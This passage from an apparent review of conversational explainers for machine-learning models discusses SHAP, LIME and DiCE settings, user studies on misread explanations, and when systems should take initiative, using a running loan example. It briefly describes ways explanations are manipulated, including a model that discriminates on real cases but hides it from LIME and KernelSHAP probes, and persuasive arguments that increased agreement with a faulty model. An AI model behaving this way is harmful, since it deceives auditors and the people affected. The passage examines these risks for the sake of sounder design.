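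The researchers recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. A conversational explainer already offers what-if queries and response curves for this, but a user who thinks the attribution has answered the question won't ask for them.

People often believe that an explanation tells them more than it does, even when it is accurate. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, four kinds of explanation for simple medical models. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it gave them enough information to judge and one that it did not, and they could answer "cannot infer from the explanation". They did much better on the first kind of statement. Participants who wrongly thought they could infer the answer for the second kind were more confident than those who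 recognized that they could not.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the most likely to mislead them, but the evidence is mixed. People understood global feature importance (68% correct) and a map of how two features affect the prediction (85%) better than counterfactuals (53%) or a display of the model's structure (50%). Compared with the display of the model's structure, they were significantly better at recognising the limits of counterfactuals, but not significantly worse at recognising those of feature importance or the map.

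### What nine people did with three explanations

The same lead researcher later examined how such misreadings arise. In the interviews reported in *Explanation Navigator*, nine people with no training in machine learning looked at a neural network that scores requests for a higher credit limit. One applicant, Alex, scored 31 and needed 50. Participants saw a local attribution, a counterfactual and a set of response curves for Alex, one at a time, and answered the same four questions about each using only that explanation.

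No single explanation could answer all four questions. The table shows how many participants relied on an unfounded assumption to answer a question that an explanation didn't cover.

| Question | Attribution | Counterfactual | Response curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact? | In scope | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Did the current value help or hurt? | In scope | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
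| Would a higher value raise the score? | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | In scope |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | 3 of 9 | In scope | In scope |

People generally found the answer when the explanation contained it, but when it was missing they seldom said so and instead made up a plausible rule for reading the explanation. One participant noticed that three features had negative attributions and reasoned that "their values were low and we need to increase them". If Ana applied that rule to a comparison with approved applicants, in which all three features count against her, she would take on more debt.

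Another participant chose the most important feature by looking for the steepest response curve. For Ana, years in job has the steepest curve per unit, at 0.05 a year, but her income accounts for twice as much of her shortfall. All nine participants assumed that the curves for Alex would apply to other applicants.

The researchers call these explanations *leaky*, by analogy with software that hides its workings until something goes wrong. You can read a bar chart of attributions without knowing how SHAP works if you only want to know what the bars show. But you need to know that the method compared Alex with other people to see that the chart doesn't show what to change.

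The interviewers then put all three explanations on one dashboard, so that every answer was available, but this did not reliably correct the earlier mistakes. People tended to stay with the explanation they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm it. One participant had ranked the features by their response curves, saw that the attributions seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the curves were a sound way to rank features. The verification follow-ups in Wijekoon and colleagues' framework carry the same risk, because checking one explanation against another helps only if the user knows what each can show.

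Finally, participants questioned an ordinary conversational explainer, which answered each question with a suitable explanation but didn't mention what was wrong with the previous one. They got the right information more easily, but often kept the wrong belief. One participant read about local attributions and still maintained that the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones. Another was confused by a global ranking that differed from the local one.

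Nine interviews can show how people reason but not how often they make each mistake. Every participant also committed to answers before seeing the dashboard, and used the dashboard before trying the conversation. People who started with the dashboard or the conversation might have made fewer mistakes.

### Checking the scope before answering

The remedy in *Explanation Navigator* draws on research about how people give up misconceptions. Correct information alone often leaves the old belief in place. It works better to state the mistaken idea, explain why it is wrong and supply the right one together. The system therefore treats a follow-up question as a clue to how the user has read the explanation on the screen. Suppose the officer is looking at Ana's attributions and types, "So paying off her debt wouldn't help?" The system would take four steps:

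1. *Detect the need.* The officer wants to know how a lower debt would affect Ana's score.
2. *Check the scope.* The attribution compares her present debt with the average, so it can't answer the question.
3. *State the limit.* "The zero means that her debt is average. It doesn't show what would happen if she paid it off."
4. *Offer a fitting explanation.* The system draws Ana's response curve for debt, which crosses the threshold at about 3.3, and explains why this chart answers the question.

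If the explanation on the screen already contains the answer, the system skips the last two steps and replies directly. It mentions only the limit relevant to the question, because a full list would leave the user to work out which one mattered. The original chart stays visible beside the new one so the user can compare them.

To check the scope, the language model (GPT-5.1) reads a written entry for each kind of explanation, which covers its purpose, how the software produces it and what it cannot show. The entries also list misreadings from the interviews. Ordinary functions then compute the explanations, and the language model writes the reply. People later asked the full system 1,251 questions. The researchers examined 100 of these and found that the system had chosen a suitable function for 83. An error here could lead the system to correct a user who had read the chart properly. Whether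 it should correct users without being asked is a wider question.

### The experiment with 316 people

The researchers tested the remedy in an online experiment with 316 people, again using credit scores. Each participant saw either attributions or response curves and was randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first had only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. The second could also ask questions of a version of the system that performed only steps 1 to 3, so it stated the limit but offered no other explanation. The third used the full system.

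Participants practised on two applicants, then answered ten questions about two new ones. They had no access to the conversational system while answering, so the questions tested what they had learned about the explanation rather than whether they could get the system to answer for them. Four of the questions could be answered from the explanation, and the correct answer to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

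| Questions answered correctly | Explanation only | Scope statement | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, overall | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Attributions, in scope | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Attributions, out of scope | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Response curves, overall | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| Response curves, out of scope | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Two of the overall figures for attributions don't match the separate scores for in-scope and out-of-scope questions. With four questions in scope and six out of scope, the overall figures should be about 44.3% for explanation only and 71.6% for the full system, not 49.3% and 76.0%. The improvement is about 27 percentage points either way.

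On out-of-scope questions, people shown only attributions recognised the limit 28.7% of the time. This is about what random clicking would produce, since each question had three or four options, but their confident reasoning in the interviews suggests they probably weren't clicking at random. A scope statement raised the figure by 21 points, and the full system added another 16. For response curves, the full system added more, about 26 points.

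Scores on the in-scope questions rose by about 12 points for attributions with either version of the system, and by 13 points for response curves with the full system. These scores should have fallen if the conversations had merely taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often.

Some of the conversational groups' advantage over the explanation-only group may come from extra time and different instructions. The explanation-only group took 10.1 minutes on average, compared with 15.7 for the conversational group with scope statements and 16.2 for the one with the full system. Both conversational groups were also told to find out what the explanation could and could not show, and were given suggested questions about its limits. Time and instructions probably explain little of the difference between the two conversational groups, which received the same instructions and spent almost the same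 time.

The experiment did not test an ordinary conversational explainer, which would have offered a fitting explanation without stating the limit of the first one. The researchers left it out because it had failed to correct people in the interviews. The experiment therefore shows that adding a fitting explanation to a scope statement helps, but not whether the fitting explanation would work as well alone. Only the nine interviews support the claim that the scope statement adds anything, and a developer would need to know whether it does before deciding to write and maintain the scope entries.

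A language model classified 77.5% of the questions people typed during practice as outside the scope of the explanation they were viewing. That share is probably higher than in ordinary use, since the instructions encouraged people to test the limits. Among users of the full system, 65.2% of the out-of-scope questions led to another explanation, and most of the rest were about terminology or the model in general.

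## Which settings can users change, and what does each change do?

A short request can change the question an explanation answers, or only how the answer is displayed. When the loan officer typed "Compare her with the people we approved", Ana's debt went from making no difference in the explanation to counting against her. If the officer had asked for a bar chart instead, every number would have stayed the same.

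| Setting | Example request | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chart, wording or units | "Show that as a chart, in dollars." | Presentation only |
| Number of features | "Just the top two." | Presentation for SHAP, but sometimes the figures for LIME |
| Background data | "Compare her with approved applicants." | The attributions |
| Neighbourhood width | "Does that hold for people less like her?" | LIME's weights |
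| Sample count | "Run it more carefully." | The random error in LIME and most versions of SHAP |
| Outcome to contrast with | "What would get her a smaller loan?" | The counterfactual |
| Features that may change, and how far | "Leave her income alone." | The counterfactual |
| Number of alternatives | "Give me three options." | How many counterfactuals the system looks for, and sometimes which ones |

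Even a setting that changes only the presentation can hide information. Suppose Ana's attributions are −0.20 for income, +0.15 for debt and −0.10 for years in job, and the officer asks for percentages. If the system ignores the signs, it will report 44%, 33% and 22%, and the officer will no longer see that Ana's debt helped her.

### Whom the case is compared with

*Background data* are the cases against which an attribution method compares the case it is explaining. For a score that only adds up its terms, and with independent features, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give a short formula for SHAP:

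attribution = weight × (value for this case − mean value in the background data)

The earlier comparisons used an average applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 10 and 4 years in the job. Suppose the lender replaces the background data with this year's applicants, who owe more.

| Background data | Mean income, debt, years | Mean score | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
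| Earlier applicants | 50, 10, 4 | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.10 |
| This year's applicants | 50, 15, 4 | 0.75 | −0.20 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| This year's approved applicants | 60, 8, 5 | 1.21 | −0.40 | −0.06 | −0.15 |

Ana's debt of 10 is 5 below this year's average, so its attribution is −0.03 × (10 − 15) = +0.15. Her debt is 2 above the average for approved applicants, so in that comparison its attribution is −0.03 × (10 − 8) = −0.06. The attributions in each row still add up to the difference between Ana's score and the group's mean score. The officer asked for the comparison with approved applicants, but the change between the first two rows came from a routine data update that nobody asked for, which made debt the only factor in Ana's favour.

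Researchers disagree about whether this dependence on the baseline is a fault. In an experiment in *VARSHAP* (2025), changing data far from one case gave that case quite different SHAP attributions, and one feature's attribution turned negative. The paper calls this an inherent flaw, because the explanation may not reflect what drives the prediction locally. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reply in effect that different baselines answer different questions, and that the dependence is a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their result as the only correct one. That seems right for the lender, since "Why did she score below average?" and "Why did she score below the people we approved?" need different answers. If a user asks only "Why?", the reply therefore has to state which comparison it uses.

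The choice of background group matters more than which records represent it, provided there are enough of them. *RelShap* (2026) notes that using the training data or the full dataset as the background makes a negligible difference, as long as the two have similar distributions. Small samples are less dependable. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same model and the same case, using 100 background cases, a common number in SHAP's own tutorials. For one refused applicant in the German credit data, the first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. Another run ranked three different features highest, namely savings, checking account status and credit history. Replacing the background cases with a few cluster averages made the results more stable, but they could differ sharply from those computed with the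 full background data.

SHAP also needs a rule for related features. It measures a feature's contribution by hiding some features and replacing their values. The *interventional* version draws the replacements from the background data regardless of what is known about the case, while the *conditional* version uses only values that fit the known features. Suppose a model used only income, but income and years in job always rose together. The interventional version would give income all the credit. The conditional version would split the credit equally between the two features, because anyone who knew Ana's years in the job could work out her income. A loan officer is unlikely to ask for either version by name. For data in tables, Sarpong and Commey recommend the interventional version as the default.

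### How far LIME looks

To fit its simple formula, LIME makes altered copies of a case and runs the model on them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, express this as a search:

explanation of x = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The case being explained |
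| f | The model being explained |
| g, G | A simple formula, and the family of formulas LIME can choose from (usually weighted sums) |
| z, z′ | An altered copy of the case, and a simplified description of it that records which parts of the original remain |
| L | The total squared error of g over all N copies, with nearby copies counting more |
| πₓ(z) | The weight of a copy |
| D(x, z) | The distance between the case and the copy |
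| σ | The neighbourhood width, also called the kernel width |
| Ω(g) | A penalty for complexity, which in practice rules out formulas with more than K features |

A user could in principle set σ, N and K. Raising σ from 0.5 to 2 increases the weight of a copy at a distance of 1 from 0.02 to 0.78.

The width makes no difference to the slopes LIME finds for the lender's formula, because each feature has the same effect everywhere. It matters when a feature's effect varies. Suppose the lender preferred people with some borrowing history, so that the score was highest at a debt of 10 thousand and fell by 0.03 for each thousand above or below that. Dev owes 8 thousand. A straight line fitted to debts of 7, 8 and 9 thousand has a slope of +0.03 per thousand, so more debt appears to help him. It appears to hurt him if the line gives equal weight to debts of 0, 10, 20 and 30 thousand, because the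 slope is then −0.012. Each line is the best straight-line fit for its range, but an officer who reads only "debt lowers his score" can't tell which range that covers.

In SHAP, the number of features, K, only changes how many rows the software displays. LIME, however, first selects K features and then refits the weights using only those. If the features are related, asking for two instead of three can change the weights of the two that remain.

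More copies reduce random variation but take longer. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining an image classifier's prediction took about ten minutes. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns people not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting LIME's formula. A user who types "Check that again" may get different figures without changing any setting.

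### Which changes a counterfactual may suggest

People know more about counterfactual settings because these concern their own lives. Ana's three single changes were an income 10 higher, a debt 6.67 lower, or 4 more years in her job. The search settings determine which of these she sees.

DiCE, the method the Explainability Assistant uses, searches for several counterfactuals at once. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, define its objective as finding the k examples c₁ to c_k that minimise

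(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × diversity(c₁, …, c_k)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, f | The original case and the model |
| cᵢ, k | One counterfactual, and the number of counterfactuals requested |
| y | The outcome the user wants, such as approval |
| yloss | A penalty for counterfactuals that don't reach that outcome, or only barely reach it |
| dist | The distance from the original case |
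| diversity | A measure of how much the counterfactuals differ from one another |
| λ₁, λ₂ | The importance of staying close and of offering variety (0.5 and 1 by default) |

For numerical features, one version of *dist* divides each change by the feature's typical spread and then averages over the features. Suppose the spreads are 10 for income, 5 for debt and 2 for years in job. Raising income by 10 is a change of one spread, so averaging over the three features gives a distance of 0.33. The change in debt has a distance of 0.44, and the change in years has a distance of 0.67.

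For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, the diversity term is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². It is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. The table compares two pairs without *yloss*. Lower totals are better.

| Pair offered to Ana | Cost of distance | Diversity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 50, or income of 51 | 0.175 | 0.063 | 0.11 |
| Income of 50, or debt of 3.33 | 0.194 | 0.684 | −0.49 |

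The second pair is much better, although its changes are slightly larger. Without the diversity term, DiCE would favour the first pair, in which both counterfactuals suggest essentially the same change. DiCE optimises all the counterfactuals together, so asking for three instead of two can change the first two as well as adding a third.

Users can tell DiCE which features may change, within what range, and how much weight each should have. If Ana's income is fixed, she can still change her debt or her years in the job. She could also combine smaller changes, since one more year and a debt of 5 would add 0.05 and 0.15. But if she needs the loan within a year and can't get her debt below 6, she can gain at most 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17. That takes her to 0.77, so no counterfactual fits her limits. The system should tell her so, and perhaps ask which limit she could relax, instead of relaxing one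 without telling her.

Users can also set the desired outcome. If the lender gave smaller loans at a score of 0.7, Ana would need only 5 more in income to get one. The officer would have to specify the smaller loan, because "What would get her a loan?" could refer to either loan.

Constraints on one feature at a time can still produce unrealistic plans. Mothilal and colleagues describe advice to get a higher degree and become younger, and suggest filtering out combinations that violate known causal relationships. Ana's plan to stay in her job for four more years on the same income is less absurd, but her income would probably change in that time.

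### Setting constraints by asking questions

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, built a system called Glass-Box that turns ordinary questions into constraints on counterfactuals. People questioned a decision tree about credit applicants by voice or text. Glass-Box recognised three kinds of "why" question:

| Question | Constraint | Possible answer for Ana |
|---|---|---|
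| "Why?" | Change as few features as possible | An income 10 higher |
| "Why, despite her income?" | Leave income out | A debt 6.67 lower |
| "Why, given her years in the job?" | Include years in the job | 4 more years |

Users could combine the last two kinds. If they repeated a question, Glass-Box gave the next counterfactual that met the constraints, or a message that there were no more. Sokol and Flach contrast this with systems that let people click on a chart or choose a method but not change the content of an explanation.

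Users have to learn how Glass-Box interprets some wording. In everyday English, "Why did we refuse her despite her income?" suggests that her income should have helped her. Glass-Box would treat the same question as an instruction to keep her income unchanged.

Sokol and Flach collected informal feedback from 17 people, 6 at an AI conference and 11 at a public research festival. Many were satisfied with the answers and said the personalised explanations contained the information they wanted, which the default one lacked. The most common worry was that they couldn't argue with the system or convince it that a decision was wrong. The researchers approached only people who had shown interest in the device, so the feedback is mainly useful for finding problems.

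### What people do with the settings

*GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence. Its tool gives refused loan applicants three settings: how hard each feature is to change, the range they would accept, and the maximum number of features in a plan. Each difficulty label multiplies the distance of a change, from 0.1 for "very easy" through 1 for "neutral" to 10 for "very hard". "Impossible" removes the feature from the search. With the spreads used above, Ana's income plan has a distance of 1, the debt plan 1.33 and the job plan 2. Without needing to know about distances, she can mark income as "hard", which doubles the income plan's distance to 2 and makes paying off debt the plan with the smallest distance.

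Wang and colleagues asked 41 online workers to imagine that they had been refused a loan and to look for a plan they would accept. Everyone first saw five plans based on default settings. Only 8 people chose one of these, and the other 33 chose a plan based on their own settings. They typically went through three rounds of five plans. Their preferences differed so much that no single default could have suited everyone. For example, 6 of the chosen plans came from people who had marked the size of the loan "very easy" to change, and 9 came from people who had marked it "impossible".

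The study had no control group, and people kept looking until they were satisfied, so plans in later rounds had an advantage. Many people might also have chosen a plan outside the first five if a button had just produced five more default plans. The participants had no real loan at stake. Many were apparently still learning how the settings worked, since 88% of those who set an acceptable range immediately adjusted it again.

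Trying out values seems to help people decide what to set. Although the task didn't require it, 32 of the 41 participants tested hypothetical values to see how the model's score changed. They then set a preference for about half of the features they had tested, compared with 14% of the others. The controls also let people notice that the model behaved oddly. Seven reported strange plans, such as one in which asking for 13 dollars more would have secured the loan.

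### Typing, form controls and suggestions

A conversational explainer can let users type a request for a new setting, offer form controls beside the chat, or suggest an alternative for them to accept. Typing works well for a single constraint such as "Leave her income alone", but users have to know that the system accepts such requests. Sokol and Flach therefore advise designers to show clearly which parts of an explanation people can change.

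Form controls show which settings are available and make it quicker to enter many values. Glass-Box originally asked people for 13 personal details by voice, which was so tedious that the researchers switched to ten invented applicants printed on cards. They concluded that a form would have been better. A form would probably also be better for an applicant who wants to set limits for ten features. In GAM Coach, users can try different values by dragging a slider and watch the score change as they move it.

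Users need the least knowledge to change a setting when the system suggests the change. After explaining why Ana fell short of the average, the system could add, "Would you like to compare her with approved applicants instead?" The officer learns that the comparison can be changed and what the alternative means in practice. But whoever writes the suggestions influences which explanations people see.

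If a system offers several ways to change a setting, they should all update the same dialogue state. For example, when the officer types "Leave her income alone", the income slider should lock. Visible controls also show settings that nobody requested, which is useful because language models sometimes add arguments of their own. The Explainability Assistant of Krjutškov and colleagues chooses some parameters of its explanation methods from the conversation, and a doctor or engineer can check these choices only if the screen shows them.

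### How long a setting lasts and how to undo it

Suppose the officer compares Ana with approved applicants, then asks, "Why did we refuse Dev?" Dev's debt of 8 is his biggest advantage (+0.21) when he is compared with all of this year's applicants, but it contributes nothing when he is compared with approved applicants, who also owe 8 on average. If the system keeps the comparison it used for Ana without telling the officer, the officer will miss Dev's main strength.

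A sensible rule is to make a setting last as long as the thing it describes, although neither Glass-Box nor GAM Coach tested this:

| Request | What it describes | How long it should last |
|---|---|---|
| "Her income can't change." | Ana | Whenever the conversation is about Ana |
| "Compare her with approved applicants." | The current question | This answer and direct follow-ups |
| "I always want three features." | The officer's preference | The whole session, or longer |

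The officer may have meant something else, so the reply should show any setting that differs from the default. A short line under the answer is enough: "Compared with approved applicants. Switch back to all applicants?" Glass-Box kept the context for follow-up questions and told users when that context changed, but it sometimes repeated so many of the user's conditions that its answers became monologues. A line of text shown with the chart avoids this problem because people can ignore it.

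Sokol and Flach also argue that users should be able to reverse any action that changes the system's state. To do this properly, the system has to save the old explanation as well as the old setting. If it only restores the setting and runs SHAP again with a new random sample, the officer may get a third explanation instead of the first. DiCE has the same problem because its search starts from random values. In GAM Coach, people who asked for new plans lost any they hadn't bookmarked, and some participants wanted a better way to store and compare plans.

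GAM Coach can also produce a receipt for bookmarked plans. The receipt records the time, the applicant's original details, the plans and a digital fingerprint of the model, and the bank can sign it. An attribution needs a similar record to be reproducible. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for published studies would be a good basis, since it includes the exact output being explained, the background data, the treatment of hidden features, the number of samples and the random seed. A "How did you compute this?" link could show most of these details.

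### When explanation methods disagree

Users may also want to change the explanation method, which can change how features are ranked. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used LIME, SHAP and similar methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists cared whether the explanations had the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. They paid little attention to differences in the size of the numbers, because methods use different scales.

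Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Ana's attributions against all of this year's applicants and against approved applicants illustrate them, although here only the setting differs, not the method. The top two features are income and debt in one ranking and income and years in job in the other, so *feature agreement* is 0.5. Over all three features, feature agreement is 1, *rank agreement* is 1/3 because only income has the same position in both rankings, and *sign agreement* is 2/3 because debt changes sign.

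The researchers then compared six explanation methods on real data. For a neural network that predicted criminal reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several of the people tested. Disagreement was generally greater for the German credit data, which have 20 features, and greater still for text. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images (rank correlation 0.90) when both treated patches of the image as features.

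Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to about 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 86% of the responses, people used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. A menu that offers LIME and SHAP therefore gives a loan officer little control. TalkToModel chooses automatically, which at least spares users the decision.

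Often the methods disagree because they are answering different questions. Sarpong and Commey propose checking the following before treating a disagreement as real:

1. Do both methods explain the same output, and do they use the same features?
2. Do they use the same baseline and treat hidden features in the same way?
3. How large is the random error in each, compared with a longer run?

Software could do most of this automatically. If the explanations still differ, the system can report what stays the same under several reasonable settings. For Ana, it could reply: "Her income counts most against her in both comparisons, and her short time in the job also counts against her. Her debt helps her compared with all applicants but hurts her slightly compared with those we approved." This is more useful than an average of the two debt figures, which would describe neither group.

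Running several versions takes time. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, explaining 9,000 cases with one configuration of SHAP took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly 10 seconds per case. At that rate, a user would wait about 50 seconds for five runs. For models made of decision trees, a faster version of SHAP computes exact values, which have no random error.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train the predictive model so that explanation methods agree more about it. A developer can adjust how much agreement to aim for. Training for more agreement might make a model easier to explain, but it also changes the model that makes the decisions, so it isn't a setting to adjust during a conversation.

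### Choosing settings to get the desired answer

A user who can change the comparison can also keep changing it until the explanation suits them. Suppose the officer compares Ana only with approved applicants who resemble her in two of the three features:

| Approved applicants similar to Ana in | Mean income, debt, years | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt and years in job | 55, 10, 2 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
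| Income and years in job | 40, 0, 2 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Income and debt | 40, 10, 8 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |

By choosing the comparison group, the officer can make any one of the features look like the only reason for the refusal, even though each group has an average score of 0.9 and comparing Ana with similar people sounds fair. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) selects background cases that resemble the case being explained, partly to make the baseline less arbitrary. In Ana's case, the choice of what counts as "similar" would still be arbitrary.

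Developers can manipulate explanations even more than users can. *RelShap* cites research in which manipulating the choice of background data substantially distorted SHAP's results. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates in real cases but not in the artificial ones that LIME and KernelSHAP use to probe it. Removing users' settings would therefore not make explanations trustworthy.

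To make selective explanations harder to pass off as neutral, a lender can fix the comparison for official refusal letters before anyone sees the results, keep the default explanation visible next to any alternative, and record which settings staff tried. Mothilal and colleagues have a similar concern about technical settings. They use the same λ₁ and λ₂ for everyone because it seems problematic to give different people counterfactuals generated with different values.

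Ana's constraints are harder to abuse in this way. If she rules out a higher income, she gets a different suggestion, but anyone can check it by running the model on the changed application. No similar test can show that approved applicants with similar debts are the right people to compare her with. This is a good reason to let people freely choose which changes they would consider, but to set stricter limits on the comparison used in an official explanation.

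Free control over counterfactuals can also reveal the model. Ana's three single changes are 10 in income, 6.67 in debt and 4 years, and all add the same amount to her score, so anyone who sees them can work out that the lender's weights are in the ratio 2 to 3 to 5. Sokol and Flach note that each Glass-Box answer also revealed an exact threshold in the decision tree, which could help someone copy the model or cheat it. They suggest limiting the number of questions from people the operator doesn't trust, adding noise to the thresholds, or using vague phrases such as "slightly older". But "a slightly higher income" would be of little use to Ana, who needs to know whether 48 would be enough.

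## When should the system take the initiative?

The system takes the *initiative* when it, rather than the loan officer, proposes what to discuss next, for example by asking, "Would you like to compare her with approved applicants instead?" In a *mixed-initiative dialogue*, either side can do this. An early example is AIDE, a program that helped people explore a dataset. The introduction to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of three essays from 1999, describes AIDE as both suggesting steps and responding to the user's guidance about what to do next.

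Some forms of initiative barely disturb the officer, while others determine the whole conversation:

| Form | Example | What the officer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested question | A button under the answer: "What would have got her approved?" | Nothing |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean Ana or Carla?" | Reply before getting an answer |
| Unrequested caveat | "This doesn't show what would happen if she paid off her debt." | Read something about a question nobody asked |
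| Check of understanding | "If Ana paid off her debt, would her score rise, fall or stay the same?" | Answer a test question |
| Fixed route | Role, question, explanation, objections and questionnaire, in that order | Follow the designers' order |

The table is ordered by how far the system moves from the officer's question. A clarifying question may take longer to deal with than a one-line caveat, but it helps with a request the officer has already made.

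### A fixed route: behaviour trees

The iSee project built a chatbot that leads users along a prepared route. Wijekoon, Corsar and Wiratunga (2022), in *Behaviour Trees for Creating Conversational Explanation Experiences*, describe the route as a *behaviour tree*, a structure that developers also use to control robots and game characters. Each end point of the tree carries out one step, such as asking a question or running an explanation method, and then counts as a success or a failure. Two kinds of branching point set the order:

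- A *sequence* node runs its branches from left to right until one fails.
- A *priority* node runs its branches from left to right until one succeeds.

The top of the iSee tree is a sequence. The chatbot greets the user, asks questions to find out what kind of user they are, lets them pick or type a question, gives an explanation, deals with any disagreement and ends with a questionnaire.

The explanation step can be a priority node. For Ana, its branches might be an attribution, a counterfactual and a comparison with similar applicants. If the officer reads the attribution and isn't satisfied, that branch fails and the chatbot runs the counterfactual. If the officer is satisfied, the branch succeeds and the chatbot skips the others.

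Users can leave the route. A new question in the middle of an explanation takes the conversation back to the question step, and a disagreement can do the same. Developers can swap one branch for another, so that a loan applicant and a trainee loan officer get different explanations from the same chatbot.

Wijekoon and colleagues evaluated how well the design adapts to different uses, such as loan decisions and X-rays of fractures, but not whether people learn more by following it. The stopping rule is a weak point because the chatbot moves on when the user is satisfied, and a loan officer who has misread Ana's attribution may still be satisfied with it.

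### The case for guidance

If an officer thinks the zero for Ana's debt means that paying it off wouldn't help her, the officer has no reason to ask about it. A system that only answers questions will therefore fail to correct some of the people who most need it.

People often don't ask for useful information even when they can. Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Model Transparency*, added *domain knowledge* to a conversational explainer. This is general information about the subject that doesn't come from the model, such as why lenders care about savings. The 32 participants asked the system about predictions of who would get credit or who would survive the sinking of the *Titanic*. Each had one conversation in which domain knowledge was available, but only 44% requested it. Some may not have been interested, and others may not have realised what they could ask for, because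 after showing an attribution the system only asked whether it could help with anything else.

Research on teaching suggests that prompting users helps with the first problem. In *Should AI Ask First?* (2026), an experiment from the Technical University of Munich, 81 people watched a 14-minute video about Bayes' theorem with an AI mentor available. The mentor waited for questions from one group but started short exchanges with the other at natural breaks, such as the beginning of a new chapter, unless the learner had just used it. In the first group, 31.8% never interacted with the mentor, compared with 8.1% in the second. The average number of messages was 2.89 in the first group and 10.51 in the second.

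However, the second group did not learn significantly more. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) had a better result in a tutoring study of students who scored low on conscientiousness and on "need for cognition", roughly the enjoyment of mental effort. Earlier research had found that such students tend to ignore explanations of a tutoring system's hints, although they benefit when they read them. Personalising the explanations for these students significantly increased their use of the explanations, their understanding of the hints and their learning. Students in both studies had a subject to learn, whereas a loan officer may just want to finish a file.

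### The case for user control

Every interruption takes attention, and an officer who sees the same caveat under 40 applications may have stopped reading it by the time it matters. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) lists wrong guesses about what users want and bad timing among the main problems with software that acts on its own. In the Munich experiment, people whose mentor spoke first also felt they had less choice and control.

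A more serious objection is that whoever chooses the evidence can steer the conclusion, even if all the evidence is true. Suppose the system tells an officer that Ana was refused, then asks, "Do you want to know why time in a job matters to lenders?" An officer who accepts will hear reasons for the refusal. If the system instead asks, "Do you want to know how close she was?", the officer will learn that one more year in the job and a debt of 5 would have been enough, which makes the refusal look like a near miss.

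*Towards a Deeper Understanding*, by Feustel, Schindler and colleagues, provides some evidence of this kind of steering. People had seldom requested domain knowledge in 2024, so the researchers' 2025 system offered it after each attribution, with questions such as "Do you want to know more about why savings is relevant?" People then used it in 76% of the conversations where it was available. The offer probably accounts for much of the increase, but the researchers also replaced the *Titanic* predictions with a diabetes test and did not randomly assign people to the old or new system.

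The 80 participants entered details for a credit application and a diabetes test, received predictions and questioned the system about them. Half dealt with accurate models. The other half had faulty ones, which the researchers had trained on data with every outcome reversed. Participants then rated their agreement with the decisions from 1 to 5:

| Predictions | Agreement without domain knowledge | Agreement with domain knowledge |
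|---|---|---|
| Credit, faulty model | 3.30 | 4.15 |
| Credit, accurate model | 3.56 | 3.67 |
| Diabetes, faulty model | 3.13 | 3.12 |
| Diabetes, accurate model | 3.62 | 4.19 |

Feustel and colleagues had expected domain knowledge to help people spot the faulty models. Instead, after correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was greater agreement with the faulty credit model. They warn that well-structured arguments can persuade people to accept wrong decisions uncritically, and suggest that a system signal uncertainty or encourage users to reflect when its explanations might mislead.

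This is probably because general arguments don't depend on what the model has done. "Savings matter to lenders" is true whether a model counts savings for or against an applicant. In a sample conversation from the 2024 system, a user asks why a high credit amount increases the chance of acceptance. The system replies that larger loans are riskier for lenders, which would explain the opposite effect.

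The size of the effect is uncertain. Only 13 conversations about the faulty credit model included domain knowledge. The comparison group of 27 contained both people who never had access to this knowledge and people who had access but didn't use it, so those who accepted the offer may already have been more inclined to agree.

Offering domain knowledge also seems to have displaced counterfactuals, which could have been more useful. People received counterfactuals in 71% of conversations without access to domain knowledge, but in only 36% with it. This was partly because the system gave priority to domain knowledge and fell back on counterfactuals when it had none. But a counterfactual for a faulty credit model might have revealed that the applicant needed *less* in savings, which no general argument about savings would show.

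### Horvitz's rule for speaking up

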